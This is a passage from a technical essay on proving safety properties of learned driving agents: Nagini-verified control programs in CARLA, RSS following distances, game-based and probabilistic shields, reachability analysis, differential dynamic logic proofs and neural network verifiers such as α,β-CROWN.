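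The rule requires the car not to move forward, but the assertion requires the brake value to equal 1.0. In CARLA, a program sends the vehicle a brake value between 0 and 1, and the simulator applies it on the next tick (one step of simulated time). The car then slows down over many ticks.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, the threshold is 10 m, and full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

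v² / 2a = 20² / (2 · 8) = 25 m

but it has only 10 m. Its speed at the obstacle is

√(20² − 2 · 8 · 10) = √240 ≈ 15.5 m/s

or about 56 km/h. If the brakes act at once, the approach looks like this:

| Time since the flag turned true | Gap | Speed | Brake value | Assertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 10 m | 20 m/s | 1.0 | true |
| 0.25 s | 5.25 m | 18 m/s | 1.0 | true |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 16 m/s | 1.0 | true |
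| 0.56 s | 0 m | 15.5 m/s | 1.0 | true |

The program and Nagini both work correctly here. The car moves forward in every row, so it violates the rule as worded from the first row on, as any moving car would. The assertion is provable because the program can control the brake value, but the change in meaning removes the assertion's connection with collisions.

The delay slightly raises the speed at impact, to 16 m/s. With 20 steps per second, a car at 20 m/s covers 1 m before the first braking command takes effect, which leaves only 9 m for braking.

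Under these assumptions, a threshold of 10 m is adequate for speeds up to about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), so the same program could be safe in slow town traffic. Fixed thresholds are common in CARLA examples. MathWorks demonstrates an emergency brake that reacts when lidar measures less than 10 m, and its car stops about 10 m from the vehicle ahead, which is possible only at very low speed. The example agents that come with CARLA also use a fixed braking distance for emergency stops. Calculating the threshold from the motion of both vehicles would fix the worked example, but the argument would then have to include a vehicle model.

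### Checks within single calls cover the whole drive

An assertion describes one moment in one call of a method, while the operator □ in the rule covers the whole drive. For the assertion to establish the rule, the program has to call the method at every step and send the resulting command to the car unchanged.

In CARLA's example agents, an endless loop calls a method named `run_step`, which returns a command, and then applies that command to the vehicle. If Nagini has proved that `run_step` returns a full braking command whenever the hazard flag is true, the property holds for every call. But code outside the method can still change the command before it reaches the car. For instance, another line might average each command with the previous one to make the ride more comfortable. After a braking command of 0, the first full braking command would then reach the car as 0.5, even though the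 assertion inside `run_step` was true.

The original formula is also harder to check within a single call because it compares two successive steps, and the call has only the current flag unless the program stores the previous one. The stricter formula needs no memory, so it is much better suited to such a check.

Time is the harder part, because "next" in LTL means the next step and doesn't specify how long a step takes. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the simulator by default runs as fast as possible without waiting for the driving program, and the length of its steps varies. This asynchronous mode is still the default in CARLA's current documentation. If the driving program needs 0.3 s to read its data and run a network, a car at 20 m/s covers 6 m between two checks. A gap of just over 10 m to a stationary obstacle could shrink to just over 4 m by the next check. The car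 would then hit the obstacle at more than 18 m/s, even though the assertion was true in both calls.

CARLA also has a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the program before each step. The documentation recommends combining it with steps of fixed length and advises against steps longer than 0.1 s, because the simulated physics becomes unreliable. With steps of 0.1 s, the car in the example covers at most 2 m between checks. On a real road, the car would keep moving while the program runs, so the engineers would need a guaranteed upper limit on the program's running time. Nagini can prove that a method terminates if the programmer asks for it, but that proof does not limit how long the method takes.

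### The verified program is the one that runs

Nagini accepts only part of Python. It requires type annotations, and it doesn't support features such as code that generates other code while running. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore verified a typed, annotated version of their program. The result applies to the program that drove in CARLA if the two versions behave the same way. If someone later corrects a fault in only one version, the two will no longer match, and the verifier won't give a warning.

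Nagini's design reduces the risk, since a tool can automatically remove the contracts before execution and leave an ordinary Python program, so the verified file and the running file can in principle be the same. But a driving program calls the simulator and a machine-learning library, whose code Nagini cannot inspect. The programmer writes contracts for them, and the verifier assumes they are correct. An incorrect contract for the function that returns other vehicles' positions could make a false assertion provable.

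*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) addresses this problem. VeriPy places its contracts in comments, so Python ignores them and the body of the code stays the same. It also requires the programmer to state what the component assumes about the libraries it depends on. It works for smaller, sequential components, and the paper does not claim that it covers more of Python than Nagini or takes less effort. A driving program with a simple control loop might fit within those limits, but the models of the simulator and the network would still be assumptions.

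The verifier is also a program and may contain faults. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* addresses one step in the verification process, the translation from Viper into another verification language, Boogie. For each translated program, the method generates a proof that connects the Viper version with the Boogie version. It covers only a subset of Viper and does not cover the earlier translation from Python to Viper.

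A second, independent verifier can also add confidence. Farias, Menezes and colleagues (2024) presented ESBMC-Python, which translates Python into formulas for a solver by a different route. It uses bounded model checking, which examines executions up to a set length. This can cover every execution of a single call without long loops, but only a limited number of rounds of an endless driving loop. If the two tools agreed, a fault in either would be less likely to go unnoticed, but neither would detect a wrong assumption about the simulator that they shared.

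Of the five premises, this one seems the easiest to secure with ordinary engineering. ETH Zurich still maintains Nagini, and the current package runs on Python 3.12 to 3.14. A team starting today could write its program entirely within the part of Python that Nagini supports.

### The lane-change agent gets the car out of the way

Once the program triggers a lane change, the safe-distance rule no longer requires the car to stop. From then on, a learned agent controls the car at a distance that the program classifies as unsafe.

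There is a good reason for this exception. Suppose the car in the earlier example has to move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle, and its tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s². Ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheels, the manoeuvre lasts

√(2 · 2 / 8) ≈ 0.71 s

during which the car travels about 14 m. Stopping takes 25 m. At a distance of 18 m, then, going round the obstacle can succeed when braking cannot, and a rule that always demanded full braking would cause a crash.

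At 10 m the exception no longer prevents a collision, because the car reaches the obstacle after half a second, having moved only 1 m sideways. Even at 18 m, the car avoids a collision only if the agent steers hard enough and the next lane is free. The limited steering range may make this harder, because a limit that prevents violent swerves in normal traffic also slows an emergency manoeuvre.

The proof covers none of this. In the sketch above, the lane-change flag sends the program into the `else` branch, where the assertion holds for any action. If the agent ignored the neighbouring lane and accelerated straight ahead, every assertion would still be true. An additional rule could require the neighbouring lane to be free before a lane change begins. It would be as easy to prove as the others and would depend on another flag. Whether the agent then completes the manoeuvre depends on the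 network and the car's motion together.

The "simple guarantees" expected from the agents become harder to provide at this point. A limit on the steering value is simple and holds by construction, but "once triggered, the agent leaves the lane before reaching the obstacle" is a closed-loop property, which the division into program and agents was meant to avoid.

### What the division achieved

Gangopadhyay and colleagues still had a reasonable case for their design. Unlike a single network trained for the whole driving task, their program has lines they could attach assertions to, and a reader can trace which flag led to which command. If a car fails to brake at a red light, engineers can check whether the flag was wrong or the command never reached the brakes, instead of searching through weights.

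Engineers can also change the agents without repeating the verification, provided the program calls them in the same way. For example, they can retrain the agent for driving straight or replace its DQN with a DDPG version. The same would apply to a network as large as the Gigaflow policy.

Dividing the task also reduced the number of training steps the agents needed, compared with both a flat and a hierarchical DQN. In the flat DQN, one network had to learn the whole task. The hierarchical DQN used an upper-level network to learn which subtask to pursue and lower-level learning to carry it out. In the 2021 design, people wrote the upper level by hand, so no network had to learn when to turn or change lane, and each agent only had to learn a short manoeuvre with a reward designed for it.

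That advantage is real, but the comparison somewhat favours the hand-written design, because counting training steps leaves out the hours people spent writing and checking the program. The advantage also matters less now that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues have trained one network for the full driving task in under ten days on a single machine. A developer in 2026 would therefore choose the division mainly for the provable rules.

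The study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2022. In the same year, another group published *adaptive decision making at the intersection*, which also splits a driving task in CARLA, using three subtasks at an intersection. Its method combines basic motions with hierarchical reinforcement learning so that the system can accumulate and reuse knowledge. The method performed best among those compared. This supports the view that smaller tasks are easier to learn, though the evidence comes from simulated driving and does not bear on the proof of a program around the agents.

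Gangopadhyay and colleagues also tested their complete system of program and agents on routes with 120 other vehicles and in ten pre-crash scenarios. The scenarios follow a classification by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, of the situations that typically come before a crash. CARLA's *release 0.9.2* (2018) introduced several scenarios of this type, including ones where the vehicle ahead slows down, the car loses control on a bad road surface, or another vehicle runs a red light.

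Such tests are valuable because they exercise the parts of the system that the proof leaves out, though ten scenarios can reveal little about how often rare failures occur. For example, the red-light rule governs only the ego vehicle, so it doesn't help when another vehicle runs a red light. On a slippery surface where full braking slows the car by 3 m/s every second, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 67 m instead of 25 m.

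## Making the safety wrapper account for how cars move

A wrapper with a fixed 10 m threshold brakes too late for a car travelling at 20 m/s. To intervene early enough at any speed, it needs a vehicle model and assumptions about traffic. The guarantee can then change from "the program sent the braking command" to "no collision occurs as long as the assumptions hold".

### A minimum distance that depends on speed

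Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaced the fixed threshold with a formula. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at Mobileye as an alternative to proving safety through test mileage. They estimated that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

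The formula covers two cars in one lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The gap must make up the difference between the distances the two cars need to stop:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

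For a car at 20 m/s, a stationary obstacle, a response time of 0.1 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², this gives

2 + 0.015 + 20.3² / 16 ≈ 27.8 m

which is almost 18 m more than the fixed threshold. The program barely has to change. In the Python sketch of the safe-distance rule, `THRESHOLD` becomes a call to a function that computes d_min, and the proof about the hazard flag goes through as before. But the flag now has a physical meaning that supports an argument about collisions.

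That argument also needs a rule for what the car does once the gap is unsafe. Under RSS, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for the response time, must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again, and must not move off from a standstill while the gap is unsafe. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over the drive. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the required response, because the formula allows for exactly that response. The response ends with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

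It also depends on the value of B, which the rear car cannot measure. If both cars in the example travel at 20 m/s, the minimum distance varies widely:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 2.8 m |
| 10 m/s² | 7.8 m |
| no limit | 27.8 m |

With no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the formula treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. A low limit keeps traffic moving, but the proof fails when the front car brakes harder than assumed. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 3 m, which is safe if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle can hit it after about 1.3 s at a relative speed of 3.7 m/s. The ego vehicle's own brakes matter just as much, especially on a slippery road. Shalev-Shwartz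 and colleagues want regulation to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

RSS is designed to keep the car from causing accidents, and one of its rules forbids reckless cutting in. Even with well-chosen values, it does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop them from driving into it, and if another driver cuts in 5 m ahead, the gap may be unsafe from the start. In a single lane, RSS guarantees only that the car will not hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle never reverses and never brakes harder than B.

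### Shields computed by solving a game

The RSS formula was derived by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that computes a wrapper, or shield, from an LTL safety property and a finite model of the surroundings. The model doesn't have to be precise, but it must include everything the surroundings can do.

The algorithm turns the property into an automaton, as in model checking, and combines it with the model to form a game. At each step, the system chooses an action, and the environment, treated as an opponent to cover the worst case, can respond with any outcome the model allows. A state is winning if the system can avoid unsafe states forever from that state, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a winning state.

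A small example shows how the algorithm finds these states. A car moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. It can change its speed by at most one before each move, and the vehicle ahead may stay still or advance one cell. A gap of zero or less is a collision.

- Round 1: the algorithm marks the states in which even braking can lead straight to a collision. These are speed 2 with a gap of one cell, and speed 3 with a gap of one or two.
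- Round 2: it marks the states in which every action can lead to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with a gap of three, because braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of one.
- Round 3: it finds nothing new, so all remaining states without a collision are winning.

Suppose the car is at speed 2 with a gap of six. If the vehicle ahead stays put, accelerating would take the car to speed 3 with a gap of three. The car would not have crashed yet, but it could no longer avoid a collision, so the shield blocks acceleration and allows the car to brake or hold its speed.

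Engineers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of allowed actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield after the agent also works with a network that is already trained. If the agent ranks its actions, as a DQN does, the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a DQN agent that drove round a block in a simulated area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the algorithm built the shield in two seconds. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training.

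This case was easy because there was no other traffic. At full lock the car turns in a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels is plenty of room to turn away from a wall. Adding vehicles would bring back state explosion. Marzari and colleagues wrote in 2026 that shields had so far been demonstrated mainly in small, discrete settings.

Training with a shield can also make an agent dependent on it. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. If the training algorithm credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", nothing discourages that choice, and the final policy may contain many unsafe actions that are harmless only because the shield overrides them. Penalising overridden choices discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may still remain in the policy. With or without the penalty, the shield has to stay on after training.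 If it is removed, an agent that never experienced the consequences of its mistakes could drive worse than one trained without a shield.

### Accepting a small probability of collision

A game-based shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. At a busy junction, where a pedestrian might step out at any moment, it may leave the car with nothing to do but wait. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, replaced the absolute requirement with a minimum probability. Their property was

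¬collision U goal

with a threshold of 0.9999. A car that waits forever does not satisfy it, because it never reaches the goal.

For each state s and action a on a grid, their method calculates P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of satisfying the property after taking that action. It starts with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and repeats the update

P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

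until the values settle. The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An action is acceptable if its value exceeds 0.9999. The agent may choose freely among acceptable actions, and if there are none, the wrapper takes the action with the highest probability.

Bouton and colleagues trained a DQN agent to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it had to avoid another car and a pedestrian. Their grid had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, which makes over 23 million combinations. To avoid this larger problem, they solved the task separately for the car and for the pedestrian and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both. If none remained, the ego vehicle braked hard. They ran 10,000 simulations:

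| Controller | Collision rate | Average time steps to cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Ordinary DQN | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| DQN restricted to acceptable actions | 0.00% | 28.5 |
| Random choice among acceptable actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |

The restriction eliminated the observed collisions with a moderate slowdown, as the restricted DQN took 28% longer than the ordinary one. With only a pedestrian to avoid, the restricted agent was faster, taking 17.2 steps against 22.7. Raising the collision penalty was no substitute for the restriction, because at a penalty of 5 the ordinary agent stayed at its starting position.

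The random controller, which had learned nothing, also had no collisions, so the safety in this experiment came from the filter. A wrapper's guarantee therefore does not show whether the learned agent inside it would drive safely on its own. The agent determines how quickly and smoothly the car drives within the wrapper's limits, and if the wrapper fails, the proof does not cover the agent's choices.

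The trained policy also may not satisfy the property with probability 0.9999, as Bouton and colleagues claim. P(s, a) is calculated as if the car will take the safest available action at every later step, but the agent can take another slightly risky action instead. The threshold therefore limits the risk of each decision rather than that of the whole crossing. Suppose inching forward carries a collision risk of 0.009% and otherwise leaves the situation unchanged, while another action leads to the goal without risk. Inching forward is acceptable at every step, but 28 such steps add up to a risk of about 0.25%, or 25 times the permitted 0.01%. The simulations cannot establish that the collision rate is within that limit, since 10,000 runs without a collision show only, at 95% confidence, that it is below about 0.03%.

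The probabilities also come from a model of how people behave, so the calculation gives no protection against events that the model leaves out. For example, pedestrians in this model move at no more than 2 m/s, so the probability of a child running into the road at 3 m/s is zero.

### Predicting every position another vehicle could reach

Set-based prediction calculates all the positions that another vehicle could reach, given its current position and speed and assumed limits on its acceleration and braking. It does not require the probability of each movement. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) uses this kind of reachability analysis as its main tool for identifying safe actions. The thesis includes a 2020 paper with Wang and Althoff that applies set-based prediction to a lane-changing agent.

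The calculation runs while the car is driving. Krasowski argues that verifying a trained policy in advance is infeasible for many such tasks, because the proof would have to cover every possible traffic situation and be redone whenever the policy changed. A check made while driving only has to consider the vehicles nearby.

The wrapper filters a lane-changing agent's actions by predicting the set of positions each nearby vehicle could occupy over the next few seconds. It also calculates the area the ego vehicle would cover under each available action, and rejects an action if that area overlaps another vehicle's predicted positions at any time. The agent chooses from the remaining actions.

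For example, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and could move into the left lane, where another car is approaching from behind at 25 m/s. The wrapper assumes that this car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at most 8 m/s². The range of its possible positions is then 5 m long after one second, 20 m after two and 45 m after three. In the worst case it accelerates all the way and gains 5t + t² metres on the ego vehicle in t seconds:

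| Initial gap | Worst-case gap after 2 s | Worst-case gap after 3 s | Three-second lane change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 6 m | collision possible | rejected |
| 30 m | 16 m | 6 m | passes the check |

A collision is possible after four seconds even with an initial gap of 30 m, so the wrapper also needs a condition for the end of the prediction. It can require that a safe fallback manoeuvre exists from the final position, or assume that a driver coming up from behind will brake in time. If the wrapper allows an action only once it has a verified fallback, the car always has a safe manoeuvre to carry out when no new action passes, provided that the other vehicles stay within their predicted sets.

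Large sets make the vehicle drive cautiously. Krasowski illustrates this with a vehicle that slows down to let an obstacle pass and reaches its goal later than vehicles with weaker guarantees. Krasowski also warns in the thesis that if the safety requirement is loosely formulated, only trivial actions might satisfy it, such as standing still at an urban intersection. The designer can shrink the sets by assuming that others obey traffic rules, but then the guarantee no longer covers drivers who break them. The evaluations confirmed that the agents were safe during both training and deployment, and they typically learned at least as fast as agents that received safety information only through the reward.

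### Unbounded drives in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes the program and the car's motion in a single formula, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks proofs about it. Such a formula typically has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

"Control" is a program, and "motion" is a set of differential equations for position and speed. The star means the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "safe" holds after every possible run. The proof therefore applies to a journey of any duration.

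Proofs of this kind rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after each round of control and motion, and implies safety. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable invariant is that the car can still stop in time, or

gap > v² / 2b

The controller then has to choose actions that preserve this condition until it next runs. If it runs at least every 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s with brakes of 8 m/s² needs the following gaps:

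| Action until the controller next runs | Gap must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 25.0 m |
| Hold speed | 27.0 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.8 m |

At a gap of 26 m, only braking is safe. The minimum gap for accelerating safely equals the RSS distance, since both calculations describe the same motion. If the car starts at that distance and accelerates for 0.1 s, it uses up about 2 m of the gap and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 25.8 m to stop, which is almost exactly the distance left.

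In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a more general version for two cars in one highway lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any time within fixed limits, and the ego vehicle's reaction time and braking power may also vary within limits. If an action fails the check, a fallback brakes when the other car is ahead and accelerates when it is behind. The proof leaves the limits as symbols, so it holds for all admissible values. It excludes starting states in which a crash is unavoidable, because no controller could be safe there.

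*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the lane, then compiled the verified model to Python in a way that preserves the proof. This reduces the risk, present in the 2021 study, that the running program differs from the verified one.

The ModelPlex tool can turn a proof in dL into a formula that a wrapper evaluates at each step. Fulton and Platzer used such formulas in 2018 for a shield called Justified Speculative Control. As Prebet and colleagues describe it, the shield takes the agent's most probable action among those that satisfy the formula. It also monitors whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and it restricts the agent only when they do. This is logical because the proof doesn't apply outside its model, but it leaves the car unprotected whenever the surroundings depart from that model.

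The highway simulator that Prebet and colleagues used differed so much from the model that this monitoring would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. The shield then intervenes more often, but the proof does not cover the outcome when the simulated cars move differently from how they are modelled.

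### From checking every action to checking the network

A wrapper checks the agent's action again at every step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed that one check of the network before the drive can take its place. The network has to satisfy

invariant(s) → allowed(s, network(s))

for every state s. In the example above, this means that whenever the car can still stop in time, the network chooses an action that keeps it able to stop. If the check succeeds, the car with the network in control is safe for an unlimited time without a wrapper. The condition covers only single decisions, so it is a form of step-wise verification. The proof in dL has already dealt with the motion, and together they give a closed-loop guarantee.

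The check is still difficult because invariants contain terms such as v², while most network verifiers can handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that encloses such curves between straight segments, passes the simplified problem to an existing verifier and then checks any suspected violations exactly. The method is sound and complete for networks with ReLU units.

They applied it to a cruise-control network that follows a car travelling at constant speed. Depending on the network's size and the approximation, the tool needed between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list every region with violations. The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU units and came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The 2021 agent for driving straight is smaller, with 96 hidden units, but the two-million-parameter policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained is far larger.

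Prebet and colleagues also applied the check to the ABZ 2025 conference's case study on highway driving. The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed toward that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. A proof that the network always chose "brake" in dangerous situations would therefore not have shown that the car slowed down.

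Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network whose actions directly set the acceleration. They gave it data on up to five cars and assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it. The network failed the check, as 3.6 hours of analysis found 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment and 3,593 in a setting with braking. In one example they illustrate, braking would have prevented the crash, so the network's choice of action caused it. An improved version of the network also failed, with 4,852 and 8,713 crashes respectively.

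The verifier searches all permitted inputs for failures instead of sampling ordinary traffic, so these counts are not crash rates. But they show that neither network meets the guarantee without a wrapper, even in a single lane with a simple vehicle model.

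## What can be proved about a DQN agent's choice of action

A DQN agent suits step-wise verification well, because each of its decisions comes down to comparing the scores of a few actions. The agent never takes a forbidden action f on a set of inputs X if, for every input x in X,

max Q(x, a) > Q(x, f)

where the maximum runs over all other actions a. X is usually a box, with a range for each input, such as gaps up to 10 m and speeds from 5 to 15 m/s. Marzari and colleagues consider tools for this kind of question the most mature in the verification of reinforcement learning.

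The property depends only on how the Q-values rank the actions. It holds as long as some other action scores higher than the forbidden action f, even if the Q-values are poor estimates of future reward. A counterexample is an input in X at which f scores at least as high as every other action. Ties need a rule, and the highway agent that Prebet and colleagues trained breaks them by choosing the lower speed.

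"The agent always brakes" is a stricter requirement than "the agent never accelerates", because braking must have a higher Q-value than every other action. With ten actions, a verifier can treat this as nine separate comparisons.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider an agent with two inputs, two hidden units and two actions. The inputs are the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose d = 1 stands for 100 m and v = 1 for 30 m/s. The network computes

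h₁ = ReLU(v − d)
h₂ = ReLU(v − 2d)
score(brake) = h₁
score(keep speed) = h₂ + 0.05

The property is that the agent always brakes when d is between 0.1 and 0.2 and v is between 0.5 and 1, that is, at gaps of 10 to 20 m and speeds of 15 to 30 m/s. In this region v is always larger than 2d, so both units receive positive inputs and pass them on unchanged. The margin by which braking wins is therefore

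(v − d) − (v − 2d + 0.05) = d − 0.05

which is at least 0.05. One line of algebra has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

Closer to the obstacle, the same formula gives a negative margin. At d = 0.02 and v = 0.8, braking scores 0.78 and keeping speed scores 0.81, so the agent stays at 24 m/s when it is 2 m from the obstacle. If the region had started at d = 0 instead of 0.1, a complete verifier would have returned an input like this as a counterexample.

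### Why the general problem is NP-complete

The algebra was short because neither unit changed state inside the region. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. Checking a region is hard when its inputs produce a great many combinations of states.

Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, as shown in the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver. This means, in part, that a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Given a list of the active units, a linear program (a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints) can efficiently determine whether a counterexample with that activation pattern exists.

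The other half is that the problem is at least as hard as any other whose answers are quick to check. One way to see this is to build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause on a list, where a clause might be "x or not y or z". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The expression

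1 − ReLU(y − x − z)

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so the network also adds

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

for each variable, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For m clauses and n variables, the sum of all these terms can reach m + n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. Make this sum the score of the forbidden action, and give the only other action a constant score of m + n/2. The forbidden action can then tie for the highest score exactly when the puzzle is solvable. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network, even with a single hidden layer, would solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

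This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not designed to be hard to verify. In practice, proof time depends heavily on how many units change state within the region, so a narrow region is usually easier to verify than a wide one.

### Exact case-splitting

Exact methods go through the possible states of the units. Suppose the region in the example extends down to v = 0.3, or 9 m/s. The input of h₁ is still positive everywhere, but the input of h₂ now ranges from −0.1 to 0.8. That leaves two cases:

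- If v is at least 2d, h₂ is active and the margin is d − 0.05, as before. Its smallest value is 0.05.
- If v is less than 2d, h₂ is zero and the margin is v − d − 0.05. Its smallest value is again 0.05, at v = 0.3 and d = 0.2.

Braking wins in both cases, so the property holds in the larger region as well.

Larger networks can have too many cases to check one by one, and practical solvers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them. Reluplex first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLU conditions, then repairs the units whose values violate those conditions, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Marabou, its successor, extends this approach. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records the part responsible and skips all other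 combinations that contain it. Such methods are complete, and Marzari and colleagues recommend them for debugging because a failed proof comes with a counterexample.

### Bounds refined by splitting the region

The alternative is to calculate bounds on the scores for the whole region at once. With plain intervals, the original region (v from 0.5 to 1) gives

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
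| score(brake) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| score(keep speed) | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| margin for braking | −0.55 | 0.75 |

The property would be proved if the whole range of the margin were positive, whereas an entirely negative range would mean that every input in the region leads to the forbidden action. This range includes both signs, so the verdict is "unknown", although the true margin never falls below 0.05. The lower bound of −0.55 is too low because it combines two scores that no single input produces together: the lowest braking score, at 20 m and 15 m/s, and the highest score for keeping speed, at 10 m and 30 m/s.

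Smaller cells leave less room for such mismatches. For a cell that starts at distance d₀ and is a wide in distance and b wide in speed, the interval method gives a lower bound of

d₀ − 0.05 − a − b

The region is divided into 5 × 20 = 100 cells of 0.02 by 0.025. The lowest bound is 0.005, for the cells that start at d₀ = 0.1. All 100 bounds are therefore positive, which proves the property.

A uniform grid uses more cells than it needs where the margin is large. Between d = 0.18 and d = 0.2, five cells, each 0.1 wide in speed, would be enough instead of twenty. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole region, split it if the result is undecided, and keep splitting only the pieces that remain undecided.

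Tighter bounds can reduce the splitting further. Linear bound propagation describes each unit by a linear expression in the inputs instead of a range. In the original region, v − d and v − 2d stay unchanged, so v cancels in the subtraction and the method gives the exact margin, d − 0.05, without any splitting.

A unit that may be active or inactive is not linear, so the method encloses it between straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

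ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the larger region, with v from 0.3 to 1, the lower bound on the margin is about −0.03. This doesn't settle whether the margin is always positive, but it is much closer to the true minimum than the −0.75 from plain intervals. One split at v = 0.4 completes the proof. Above 0.4, the input of h₂ is never negative and the bound is exact. Below 0.4, the lower bound is about 0.017. The proof therefore uses two cells, whereas a uniform grid of intervals with the same cell size would use 140.

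The verifier α,β-CROWN uses a similar approach. It adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, splits units as well as regions, and processes many pieces in parallel on a GPU. Splitting units matters for agents with many inputs, because dividing a box along hundreds of dimensions quickly becomes impractical.

### What current tools can handle

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on discrete-action policies with fully connected ReLU networks, the form a small DQN takes. The tasks were aircraft collision avoidance, a formation-flying problem called Dubin's rejoin, and two standard control exercises, CartPole and LunarLander. For each task, the verifiers checked whether limited sensor noise could change the action to an unsafe one. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks long used as a benchmark, but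 the differences were larger on the reinforcement-learning policies. Methods based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best.

These results fit those of the annual competition for such tools, though its benchmarks are much more varied. α,β-CROWN took first place among 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) and also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, took second place in 2026.

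A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they discover a false "safe" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The score is therefore good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of soundness. One entrant, SobolBox, bases its "safe" verdicts on well-spread samples and numerical optimisation, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. An engineer who needs a proof needs to check a tool's method as well as its ranking.

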